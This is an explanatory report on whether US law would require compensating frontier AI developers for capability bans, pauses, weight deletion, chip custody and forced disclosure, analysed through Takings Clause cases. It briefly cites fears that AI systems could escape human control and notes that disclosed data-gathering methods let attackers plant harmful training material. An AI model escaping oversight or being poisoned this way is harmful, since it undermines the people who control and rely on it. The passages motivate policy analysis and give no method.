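# Compensating AI developers for capabilities that a safety law forbids

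## What a ban on dangerous AI capabilities would cost developers

A capability ban is a legal rule that bars firms, temporarily or permanently, from training, keeping or using artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. Legislators and researchers have drafted several, mostly because they fear that AI systems more capable than people would escape human control. The cost would fall first on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, and on their investors and lenders. Governments that closed nuclear plants, banned chemicals or shut coal mines had to decide whether to compensate the owners, and governments that ban AI capabilities would face the same choice.

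A new law could forbid a company to finish a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, when the run is mostly complete. In an example with invented figures, the company had budgeted $4 billion and paid out $3 billion, including $1 billion for computing time that it has not yet used and could resell. It expected the finished model to bring in $10 billion after the cost of serving customers.

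The company's sunk cost is $2 billion, the money it has spent and cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought. Its lost earnings are $8 billion, which is the $10 billion it expected minus the $1 billion it no longer has to spend and the $1 billion it gets from the resale. Lost earnings can also be smaller than the sunk cost. If the market had slumped before the law passed and the company expected only $2.5 billion from the model, its lost earnings would be $0.5 billion.

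### What there is to lose

Chips and data centres are a developer's most visible assets, and much of their value can survive a ban, because a chip that trains models can usually also run them for customers. Resale would offer limited help, because a ban would hit every frontier developer on the same day and all of them would be selling surplus equipment to the same few buyers. A site that suits only very large training runs could become a stranded asset, one that loses its value early because the law changed.

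Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy, and their value comes only from the uses the law allows their owner. Trade secrets, such as training methods and ways of preparing data, lose value when they are disclosed and also when nobody can use them. For example, a technique for training larger models has no buyers where the law forbids training them.

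Contracts and debt, by contrast, are claims on the developer. A ban on training does not make it unlawful to pay rent on a data centre, so the rent, electricity bill and interest still fall due. The remaining cost is the loss of expected profit, which is probably the largest item for a young company and certainly the hardest to measure.

### The forms a restriction can take

A cap on training computation is the simplest rule to write down, because it limits the number of arithmetic operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, has drafted a model agreement between states that uses such a cap. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and set a limit ten times lower for further training of an existing model. A state that discovered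 a run over the limit in progress would have to halt it, and the run could resume only if a new international agency approved. This is almost exactly the invented company's situation.

The cap is low enough that two near-frontier models of 2025 exceed it: DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 × 10²⁴ (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI, 2025).

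Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose a higher threshold for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. Their bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems. The bill sets no time limit on the pause, so it could last three months or three years, and a developer with debts would owe much more interest after the longer pause.

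The bill also sets a permanent ceiling on capability, regardless of the computation used. Sanders and Casar's published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill's text goes further. It lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors have said in a press release that today's models can do this. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw models that frontier labs have already built. He is hostile to the bill, and the new department might adopt a narrower meaning, but he bases his inference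 on the sponsors' own statements.

A ban on dangerous capabilities exposes developers to a risk that a cap on computation does not. A company can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it spends any money, but it often cannot tell what the model will be able to do until it has paid for the training and finished it.

The same bill, from Sanders and Casar, would also require deletion, with the department supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It provides for prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", the forced dissolution of a company. Dissolution would be a punishment for breaking the law, not a cost of obeying it, and no serious case for compensation covers it.

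Other proposals regulate hardware. MIRI's draft would give states 120 days to move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, into declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Owners would keep title to their chips, and a large operator might be able to declare its existing buildings. But it would give up some secrecy, because for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations the agency would receive the training code, supervised access to the data and, on request, copies of the model.

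Earlier, in March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214. It would stop the building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product approval, jobs, energy prices and several other matters, and expressly lifted the freeze. Work on half-built sites would stop too. Existing centres could keep running, and their owners might gain because nobody could add competing capacity.

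The mildest proposals limit how a company divides its computing power. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that developers devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would pause this work, since any chip not serving a customer would have to stand idle. Instead of these quotas, the group would also accept a rule that lets companies use only models at least nine months old in their own AI research. This rule would not restrict sales, but it would remove the head start that a new model gives its maker.

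These forms do very different things to the five kinds of value.

| Restriction | Chips and data centres | Model weights | Trade secrets | Contracts and debt | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | Can still serve customers; the largest training sites lose their purpose | Finished models keep their value; a halted run leaves a weak model or nothing | Methods for larger models lose their use | Rent, power and interest continue | Current sales continue; gains from stronger models vanish |
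| Ceiling on capability | Usable for permitted models | Worthless above the ceiling, even when finished | Methods that push a model over the ceiling lose their use | Customers may leave if a model becomes unlawful | Hard to predict before training ends |
| Temporary pause | Idle, or moved to serving customers | Lose ground to rivals outside the pause | Keep most of their value if the pause is short | Interest builds up with no new model to pay it | Arrives late, and rivals may take part of it |
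| Deletion of a model | Little direct effect | Total loss | Survive unless the order covers code and data | Contracts to supply that model fail | Sales of that model end at once |
| Chips moved to monitored sites | Moving costs; some buildings stand empty | Remain usable, with more outsiders nearby | Inspectors may learn some of them | Leases on emptied sites continue | Small loss, unless limits on use follow |
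| Freeze on construction | Half-built sites earn nothing; working ones become scarcer | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Builders owe lenders for unfinished sites | Growth stops at existing capacity |
| Quotas for computing power | Stay in use, mostly for customers | Keep their sale value | Published research gives some away | Revenue still covers payments | Sales continue; models improve slowly |

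These proposals make little or no provision for developers' losses. S. 4214 contains no payment clause. The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill covers destruction and dissolution but not payment. The AI Futures Project proposes no compensation, although its list of possible tools includes "taxing/subsidizing". MIRI's article on training caps attaches no payment to a halted run, and member states' contributions under its draft fund the new agency. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would "impose costs on industry and financial markets", but judge the danger of continuing to be worse.

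### Selling old models while new ones wait

Developers earn their current revenue from models they have already finished. A rule that bars new training but allows continued sales therefore preserves most of that revenue, at least at first, and spares developers the cost of the next training run. The AI Futures Project chose its quotas partly for this reason. A ban on possessing models with certain traits could instead end sales immediately.

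How well the revenue holds up depends on factors nobody has measured. If every developer moves its research chips to serving customers in the same month, the supply of AI services jumps and prices may fall. The requirement to use 25% of a company's computing power for published research works like a tax in kind. But a rule that binds all competitors frees each of them from having to replace its models every few months to keep up.

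The cost of a ban to American developers would depend heavily on foreign competition. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones halted; Scher and colleagues estimate around six months. After that, under a purely domestic ban, American companies' ageing models would compete with Chinese models that were as good or better. An international agreement would protect American sales for longer, but it might cost the companies as much or more overall because it could last for decades.

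Revenue is a poor guide to what shareholders would lose. Most businesses usually counted as AI companies do not yet make a profit, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026). Investors have paid for the profits they expect from later, stronger models. A capability ban could therefore wipe out much of a company's share price while barely affecting its sales. Whether that counts as a large loss depends on the reason for compensating it.

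### Four reasons to pay

One reason to compensate developers is that the law may require it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, and courts have tests for when a restriction on use is severe enough to count as a taking. But states have long had the authority, known as the police power, to restrict property that endangers the public, usually without paying. Congress cannot avoid a constitutional duty to pay by calling the developers reckless, and a court will not award compensation out of sympathy if no such duty exists.

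Efficiency concerns how payment affects later decisions. A government that pays nothing may ignore the developer's loss and ban too readily, and investors who expect that may avoid useful technologies along with dangerous ones. But a promise to pay creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose the invented company had known from the start that its run had an 80% chance of being banned. It stood to gain $6 billion if it finished and lose $2 billion if it did not, so it would have lost $400 million on average, and a sensible board would not have started. If the government promises to refund the $2 billion, the average becomes a gain of $1.2 billion, and the company starts a run that the government will probably forbid.

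If a ban makes the whole public safer, it seems unfair for a few shareholders to pay for it. However, developers are building the systems that create the danger, and their investors had warning. The warnings listed in the U.S. Senate bill's findings include an open letter of March 2023, with more than 1,000 signatories, that asked for a pause of at least six months, and a call by OpenAI's Sam Altman in the same year for global regulation. Someone who bought shares in 2026 has a weaker complaint than someone who invested before these warnings. People who own no shares, such as construction workers on a data centre that will never open, may also have a fair claim to compensation.

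The remaining reason to compensate developers is to buy their consent. Developers can lobby against a bill, fight it in court, move work abroad or withhold what regulators need to know, and payment might persuade them not to. This is appealing when a bill has as little chance of passing as the Sanders-Casar one, which Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress. But money may not be what the companies want most. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would support slowing or pausing development if other countries did the same, and compensation does nothing to meet that condition. The amount paid for consent would also depend on a company's bargaining power. A company that could block the law might collect more than it lost,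 while a smaller one ruined by the ban would get nothing on this ground if nobody needed its cooperation.

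## When US law requires payment for a ban on use

A developer that claimed a right to payment for a capability ban would have to sue the United States under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. If it won, it would collect the value of the property it had lost, but the ban would stay in force.

A ban on use can count as a taking even if the government acquires nothing. Courts originally applied the Takings Clause only to physical acquisitions, such as land that the army wanted for a fort, but the Supreme Court extended it in 1922, in Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon. Pennsylvania had forbidden companies to mine coal where the ground might sink under people's homes, although the homeowners had bought only the surface and had accepted the risk in their deeds. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, and that making coal impracticable to mine had much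 the same effect as destroying it. Lawyers call this a regulatory taking. A developer could make the same argument about model weights, which earn nothing for an owner who may not run them. But in 1987 the Court upheld a very similar mining law because it identified important public interests, according to Justia's *When Property is Taken*, an annotated guide to the clause.

Courts now decide such claims in three steps. They first ask whether the rule affected any property that the claimant owned. If it did, they ask whether the rule belongs to one of the few classes that always require payment, called per se takings. If it does not, they weigh the circumstances under the Penn Central test, named after a 1978 case about a railway station.

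### What a developer owns

Land, buildings and chips are clearly property, but model weights are harder to classify. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright probably does not cover weights, because they are produced by a mathematical process with no human author. Patents protect few advances in AI, and they may not count as property under the Takings Clause. In 2006 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in takings suits against the federal government, held that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. That leaves trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised as property under the clause in a 1984 case about pesticide data. A developer would therefore argue that its weights and training methods are trade secrets. Trade secret law is an imperfect fit, because a ban on running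 a model leaves the secret intact and removes only the income from it.

A right to train the next model is much harder to establish. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to state clearly what "entitlement" an AI lab has to develop models and when that entitlement begins. Their advice concerns fair procedure, but it applies to compensation too. A company that has no permit to train a more capable model, and has not started training one, can base its claim on little more than the profit it hoped to make.

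A company that loses the benefit of a contract because of government action is not always owed compensation. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), a company had agreed to buy steel plate from a mill at below the market price. The government requisitioned the mill's entire output during the First World War, and the company never got its steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract, not taken it, and so owed the company nothing. A power supplier or construction firm that lost a developer's business because of a ban would not be owed compensation either.

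### When a total loss decides the case

A ban on use does not involve physical seizure, the oldest kind of per se taking. The relevant fixed rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). In 1986 David Lucas bought two residential lots on a barrier island in South Carolina, next to plots that already had houses. Two years later the state legislature passed a law that barred him from putting up any permanent habitable building. The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good the state's reasons. The Court was suspicious of such regulations because a state might use them to put private land to public use without paying for it, for example as a nature reserve, and call it the prevention of harm. A ban on running dangerous models gives the government no similar benefit, unless its own agencies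 go on using them.

The state need not pay, however, if the owner never had the right to do the forbidden thing, because nuisance law or another established principle of property law already ruled it out. A nuisance is a use of property that seriously harms the neighbours or the public. The court must decide whether a judge could have stopped the activity without a new statute.

The *Lucas* majority said that if a nuclear power plant were found to stand on an earthquake fault, the government could make the owner remove it without compensation. This is the most useful passage in the opinion for a government defending a capability ban. The owner did nothing wrong by building the plant, and the danger was discovered afterwards, as might happen with a model whose abilities surprise its developer. However, geologists can map a fault, while experts still disagree about how likely a given AI system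 is to cause a disaster. Nuisance is also mostly state law and developed around smoke, noise and flooding, so a federal court would have to extend it some way to cover a training run.

It is also unclear whether the total-loss rule applies to anything except land. The *Lucas* majority wrote that an owner of personal property, meaning movable goods, ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. Chips are movable goods, and weights are not land. Lower courts have not settled the point. Musser describes a federal appeal over a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, in which two judges agreed that the law took trade secrets, but for different reasons. One applied the total-loss rule. The other thought that the rule covered only land, but found for the companies under the *Penn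 Central* test.

A loss must also be permanent to count as total. The Tahoe Regional Planning Agency halted most building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a development plan. Landowners argued that the agency had to pay them because they had temporarily lost all use of their land. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), six justices disagreed. They reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land's value returns when the ban ends. They held that courts should judge a moratorium under the *Penn Central* test, but added that one lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

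Whether a loss is total also depends on how much property the court measures it against. In Murr v. Wisconsin (2017), a family owned two small adjoining lots and wanted to sell one and build on the other. Land-use rules had merged the lots when they came under common ownership, so the family could not sell either separately. The loss was severe for the lot they wanted to sell, but less than 10% for the two lots together. The Court treated the lots as a single property and ruled against the family. It told judges to decide what counts as the whole property by looking at how state and local law treats the land, its physical characteristics, and how the regulation affects its value.

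The choice of unit could decide an AI case by itself. Suppose that the invented company described earlier, which lost $8 billion in earnings when a ban halted its training run, was worth $40 billion as a whole. Its loss is total if the court considers only the run, but 20% if it considers the whole company. The *Murr* factors describe land, and they give a judge little guidance on whether to count one model, all of a developer's models or the entire business. A developer might put each model in a separate subsidiary to make the unit smaller, but under *Murr* courts must follow reasonable expectations about the property, and they would probably give little weight to an arrangement made shortly before a lawsuit.

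### Weighing the loss under *Penn Central*

Courts would decide most claims over a capability ban under the *Penn Central* test. In that case, New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 53-storey office tower above it because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court considered the economic effect on the owner, how far the rule upset "investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. It ruled against the owner, which could still earn a reasonable return from the station and transfer its unused building rights to other sites. The test has no formula for combining these factors, and owners usually lose under it.

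Courts have upheld bans that caused very large losses without requiring payment. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. In 1880 the state's voters banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and his building was worth at most $2,500 for any other use. Mugler kept brewing, and the state prosecuted him. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kansas owed brewers nothing, because a valid ban on a harmful use does not appropriate property for the public's benefit. The Court reasoned that although brewing had been lawful when Mugler built, the state had given no "assurance" that its laws would stay the same.

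The result was not obvious at the time. A year earlier a federal judge, David Brewer, had ruled that Kansas could not prohibit a lawful business without paying its owner, as *State of Kansas v. Walruff* (Oxford University Press) recounts. But the Supreme Court later allowed even larger losses without compensation. In 1915 it let Los Angeles close a brickyard whose owner valued the land at $800,000 for brickmaking and $60,000 for any other use.

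*Mugler* is the closest precedent for a law that shuts down a lawful industry because it has come to seem dangerous. *Lucas* partly weakened its reasoning by establishing that a legislature cannot avoid paying for a total loss just by calling the forbidden use harmful. *Mugler*'s result, that no payment is owed, has held up better for partial losses, and the Court relied on the case again in 1958 and 1979.

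In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal ban on selling items of any age that contained eagle feathers. Dealers in Native American artefacts had acquired such items before federal law protected the birds. The Court found no taking, and stressed that the dealers could still keep, transport, donate or bequeath the items, and perhaps charge people to see them. It called lost profits alone a "slender reed" for a claim, partly because judges are not good at predicting profits. It also cited two Prohibition-era cases in which it had upheld bans on selling alcohol that owners already had in stock.

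This reasoning hurts frontier developers, whose investors have mostly paid for future profits. It would hurt them less if they could show a court a signed sale contract or a firm offer for a finished model, because the judge would not have to guess the model's value.

The character of the government's action mattered most in a wartime case. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines that it considered nonessential to shut down within 60 days, hoping that their miners would go to work in copper mines, but few did. The order lasted until June 1945. A lower court found that the owners deserved compensation, which the government estimated at between $30 million and $60 million across the industry. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). It reasoned that the government had not occupied or used the mines, that the restriction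 was temporary, and that the owners' losses were small compared with the other sacrifices of war. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that closing a mine leaves its owner no better off than occupying it.

A capability ban resembles the gold-mine order in that the government wants the activity to stop and has no use for the property, though the resemblance is weaker in peacetime. Developers could also complain that a ban singles them out. The Supreme Court said in 1960 that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens", and a law that formally applies to everyone but affects only a handful of companies comes close to that. The government would reply that only those companies are creating the risk.

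### Whether developers' own warnings defeat a claim

A government lawyer would argue that AI developers could not reasonably have expected to go on building more capable systems indefinitely, because the industry itself had warned of the dangers and the prospect of regulation. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia name AI regulation among the risks in their annual reports.

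Two court decisions support the argument. In Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by employers whom Congress had charged for leaving shared pension plans. It reasoned that they were already in a regulated field and should have known that Congress might tighten the rules. The Federal Circuit went further in a case about New York landlords who lost their tenants when the United States imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia. It held that, because sanctions laws had existed for so long, the landlords could not have expected their leases to be safe from government intervention.

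But the Supreme Court has refused to treat notice as a complete defence. Anthony Palazzolo acquired coastal wetland in Rhode Island after the state had restricted building there, and the state argued that he had taken the land with the restriction attached. The Court rejected this argument in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), because it would make any restriction, however severe, immune from claims once the property changed hands, allowing a state to "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause". Justice Antonin Scalia thought courts should give notice no weight, while Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought they should weigh it with everything else. A majority adopted her view the following year in *Tahoe-Sierra*, but did not explain how much weight notice should have.

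If a law already in force does not bar a claim, a warning that some law might one day be needed cannot bar one either. Almost every listed company warns that regulation could hurt its business, so if that were enough to bar a claim, almost none could win. A statement that future systems may need to be stopped is poor evidence that investors expected the government to withdraw the present ones. A rule that such warnings always bar claims would also discourage companies from publishing their worries, because a company that did so would lose property rights that a competitor could keep by hiding the same worries.

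Developers could also cite encouragement from the government. In Kaiser Aetna v. United States (1979), a company had dredged a channel from a private pond to the Pacific after federal officials indicated that the water would stay private. The government later demanded public access, and the Court found a taking. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a much vaguer assurance. It promised to remove rules that slow AI development, but it did not promise any company that a particular model would remain lawful. A developer would have a stronger argument if its model had passed a federal safety review, because it could cite the approval against a claim that it should have seen the ban coming.

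The warnings would probably most weaken claims for profits from systems more capable than today's, because the warnings describe those systems. They should matter less for a product that has been on sale for years, and hardly at all for people who never gave any warnings, such as the owner of a warehouse that a developer rents.

### Rules against payment, and how long they may last

The government can also avoid payment without winning a balancing test. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, collects many cases that the government won under fixed rules. Courts have applied such rules to refuse compensation when officials blew up houses to stop a fire from spreading, wrecked a home while arresting a gunman, or closed businesses during the coronavirus pandemic. They have been just as firm about national security. When the Treasury barred a citizen of Cyprus from exercising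 his stock options in an American company, the Federal Circuit rejected his claim and noted that it had done the same in every similar case.

Export controls on AI chips fit this pattern. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay within the American export limits of the time. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to ship the chip there, and Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion in orders. The government paid Nvidia nothing, and when officials later offered to license the chip, they said they expected 15% of the revenue.

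The H20 is a good parallel to Mugler's brewery, since Nvidia had followed the rules in force and the rules changed. It is limited evidence about a capability ban, though, because export controls closed one foreign market to a company that could sell almost everything it made elsewhere, and a ban would close the home market too. Nvidia also needs export licences every year, so it has good reason not to sue the department that issues them, which partly explains why it was not paid.

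A ban's defenders could invoke public health, emergency and national security together. Musser thinks the emergency and public-health rules might cover some laws that force AI companies to disclose safety information, but warns that only litigation will show whether courts agree. For a ban, much would depend on timing, because the emergency cases mostly involve a fire already burning or an army already retreating. But Congress might spend two years debating a ban meant to prevent a disaster that is still years away.

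Scholars have argued for decades about how much the clause should protect. Joseph Sax wrote in 1964 that it should guard owners against unfair treatment, not against every fall in the value of their property, and the Court drew heavily on his work when it decided *Penn Central*. Richard Epstein, the best-known academic defender of owners, holds that any rule that removes part of an owner's rights takes property, and the state must pay unless it is stopping a wrong such as a nuisance or gives the owners an equal benefit in return. Even on Epstein's view, developers seeking payment would first have to show that their models were not the kind of hazard that a neighbour could have sued to stop.

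The Supreme Court has become more favourable to property owners since 2010, as *Per Se Non-Takings* acknowledges. In 2021 it held that California had taken property from farms by letting union organisers visit workers there for limited periods. Two of the justices in the *Murr* majority, Anthony Kennedy and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, have left the Court, and a 2024 opinion contains hints that owners may be able to divide their property into smaller units, which would make total losses much easier to prove. *Per Se Non-Takings* argues that a Court that prefers fixed rules will also have to respect the many fixed rules against payment. This may be true, but none of the cases concerned AI, so the justices would be choosing which rules to extend to it.

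### What courts would probably do with four kinds of ban

A developer would very probably lose a claim over a one-year pause in training. The gold miners and the Lake Tahoe landowners both waited more than twice as long and received no compensation, and a developer could go on selling its finished models in the meantime. Its best argument would be that a half-trained model may be obsolete after 12 months, whereas the lots at Lake Tahoe were still there after 32. That might persuade a judge that the loss was permanent, but only for one training run among several. The outcome is less certain if the law sets no end date, as with the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, because a court might stop regarding the pause as temporary after three or four years.

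The government would probably also win a case about a permanent ceiling on capability if the ceiling was above what developers had already built. *Mugler* allows a permanent ban on a dangerous line of business, and *Allard* makes the loss of hoped-for profits a weak basis for a claim. The developer would still have its existing models, its customers and chips that it could use for other work. The government's case would be weaker for a finished model above the ceiling. The owner's claim would be closer to one over a product ban, because the owner would lose an existing model that was expensive to make.

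The outcome is harder to predict when the law bans a model already on sale. If the law stopped only sales and let the developer keep the weights and use them internally, *Allard* would apply almost directly, and the developer would probably lose. If the law forbade all use, the developer would have nothing like the rights the dealers kept in *Allard*, and could argue that it had suffered a total loss. To win on that argument, it would need a court to apply the total-loss rule to trade secrets, which is unlikely given *Lucas*, and to treat the single model as the unit of property. The government would still be more likely to win, but only slightly if the company has only one product. A startup that lost the only model it sold would have a far better case under *Penn Central* than Google would.

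Developers' strongest claim concerns a data centre with no lawful use left. *Lucas* applies directly to land, so a court would probably order payment if the rule were permanent and the site idle. The government would struggle to use the nuisance exception, because the danger comes from the models, not the building. But total loss would be hard to prove, because a data centre that cannot train large models can usually serve customers with permitted ones. Even if that were unlawful, someone might buy the site as a warehouse. Palazzolo said he had lost more than $3 million, but his wetland claim failed the total-loss test because he could still build on a part of his land worth $200,000. Most data centre owners would also have land that kept some value, so they would have to rely on *Penn Central*. The owner with the best claim would be a landlord who had borrowed to build a single site for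 a developer, had never spoken about the dangers of AI, and could find no other tenant.

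## Seizing, destroying or disclosing models, chips and secrets

The US government owed nothing to the owners of the gold mines it closed during the Second World War, but it had to pay when it seized coal mines. Officials took over the coal mines in 1943 to avert a strike, and they required managers to act as the government's agents and put up placards reading "United States Property!" The Supreme Court held in United States v. Pewee Coal Co. (1951) that the seizure was a taking, even though it lasted less than six months and the company's staff kept running the mine.

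If a safety law only limits what developers may do with their chips and models, a court will usually apply the Penn Central test, under which owners tend to lose. If officials take possession of them, the government must normally pay, even if the loss is small and the reason is good.

The result in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) depended on whether the government took raisins or only limited their sale. Marvin and Laura Horne grew raisins in California, where a federal scheme kept prices up by holding part of the crop off the market. In 2002 it required growers to hand over 47% of their raisins in return for a share of any profit left after a government committee sold them. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them the raisins' market value of about $480,000, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the demand was a taking and that the Hornes owed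 neither sum. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much. But a limit would have been a regulation, and the Hornes would probably have lost.

### Taking custody of chips

*Horne* established that the rule on physical seizure covers movable goods as well as land. If officials physically removed a developer's chips, the developer would almost certainly win, and only the amount of compensation would be in dispute. Leaving the developer with legal title would not help the government much, since the Hornes won even though they had kept a financial interest in their raisins. Returning the chips later would not help much either, because the government would still owe something like rent for the months it had held them.

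MIRI's draft treaty is harder to classify. Owners would keep title to their chips but have to move large clusters to declared sites. If the owner still ran the site and sold computing time there, a court would probably treat the rule as a limit on use, combined with inspections. If an agency ran the site and decided who could use the chips, the arrangement would look more like the seizure of the coal mines.

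Cautious legislators would therefore leave chips in their owners' buildings and restrict what the chips may run. To remove chips from private ownership, legislators could offer to buy them. They could also make confiscation a penalty for breaking the law, because courts do not treat forfeiture of property used in an offence as a taking.

The government might still want to seize chips for its own AI work. A former technical employee of a frontier lab, jhallard, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that new chips take months or years to arrive, but a government could repurpose an existing data centre within weeks. Developers would have their clearest claim to compensation in this case, because the public would get the use of their property.

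### Ordering developers to delete weights

An order to delete weights destroys the property without giving it to anyone. The Supreme Court considered a similar order in Miller v. Schoene (1928), where Virginia had told landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. The owners received $100 towards the cost of felling and nothing for the living trees, and the Court found no violation of their rights. However, they could still use the timber, while a developer that deletes a model has nothing left of it to sell.

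The closest modern parallel is the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency declared them machine guns, which a 1986 law forbade people to own. Owners had 90 days to destroy or surrender them, without payment. Over the previous decade, the agency had repeatedly told manufacturers that such devices were legal.

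In McCutchen v. United States (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected the owners' claim for compensation. It reasoned that the 1986 law already banned machine guns and gave the agency power to interpret the ban, so owners had always held their bump stocks subject to the risk that the agency would classify them as machine guns. The court therefore found no property right for the government to take. A different appeals court had reached a similar result in 2020, when owners challenged Maryland's ban on the devices. It found no physical taking because Maryland did not require owners to hand the devices to the state or anyone else.

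These decisions help a government that wants dangerous models deleted, but *McCutchen* is weaker than it looks. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns and that the agency had no authority to ban them. The Federal Circuit's general point, that an older law can limit what an owner acquires, may survive, but its application to bump stocks rested on a reading of the 1986 law that the Supreme Court has rejected. There is also no AI equivalent of the 1986 law, and no federal statute forbade possession of today's models when developers trained them.

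Congress could make compensation claims over future models easier to defeat by passing a general ban now and letting an agency decide which models it covers. A developer that then trained a model would own it subject to the agency's power, much as the Federal Circuit thought gun owners held their property subject to a similar power. The statute would do little to defeat claims over models that already existed when it passed.

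The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to destroy face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Such orders are remedies for alleged wrongdoing, so they offer little support for deleting a lawfully trained model without compensating its developer.

The most important fact in a deletion case could be whether the government keeps a copy. If officials deleted a company's copies and kept one for the armed forces, they would have acquired the model, and the developer could rely on *Horne*. A statute could forbid any agency to keep or use the weights. It could also let a company deposit them with a private custodian instead of deleting them, and recover them if a court later struck down the law. Gun owners who had destroyed their bump stocks by 2024 had no such option. But somebody could steal a stored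 model, and legislators who consider a model extremely dangerous may reasonably prefer to require its deletion and risk having to compensate the developer.

### Forcing disclosure of training methods

Disclosure threatens AI developers more than most companies because trade secrecy is often their only legal protection. Copyright and patents cover little of what they own. Musser points out that AI progress comes mostly from better selection of data, more computing power, good management and accumulated know-how. Few of these are specific enough to describe in a patent application, but trade secret law can protect them, along with the resulting model weights. That protection ends when the secret becomes public, whereas a patent holder can publish an invention and still stop competitors from using it.

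Developers also have practical reasons to resist even modest disclosures. A competitor can train a cheaper imitation of a model by studying its answers, and someone who knows how a company gathers its data can plant harmful material where the company will collect it.

The leading case on disclosure is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984). Pesticide makers had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell their products. Monsanto objected when the agency used and disclosed its data. The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

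- Before 1972, the pesticide statute did not say whether the agency could disclose the data. Monsanto had no claim, because a company in a heavily regulated industry should have known that the government might decide to publish.
- Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After 1978, the statute openly allowed disclosure of health and safety data. Monsanto had no claim, because it had submitted its data knowing the terms and had received permission to sell pesticides in return.

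Courts disagree about how far this reasoning extends. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the First Circuit struck down the Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, although tobacco was heavily regulated. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without payment.

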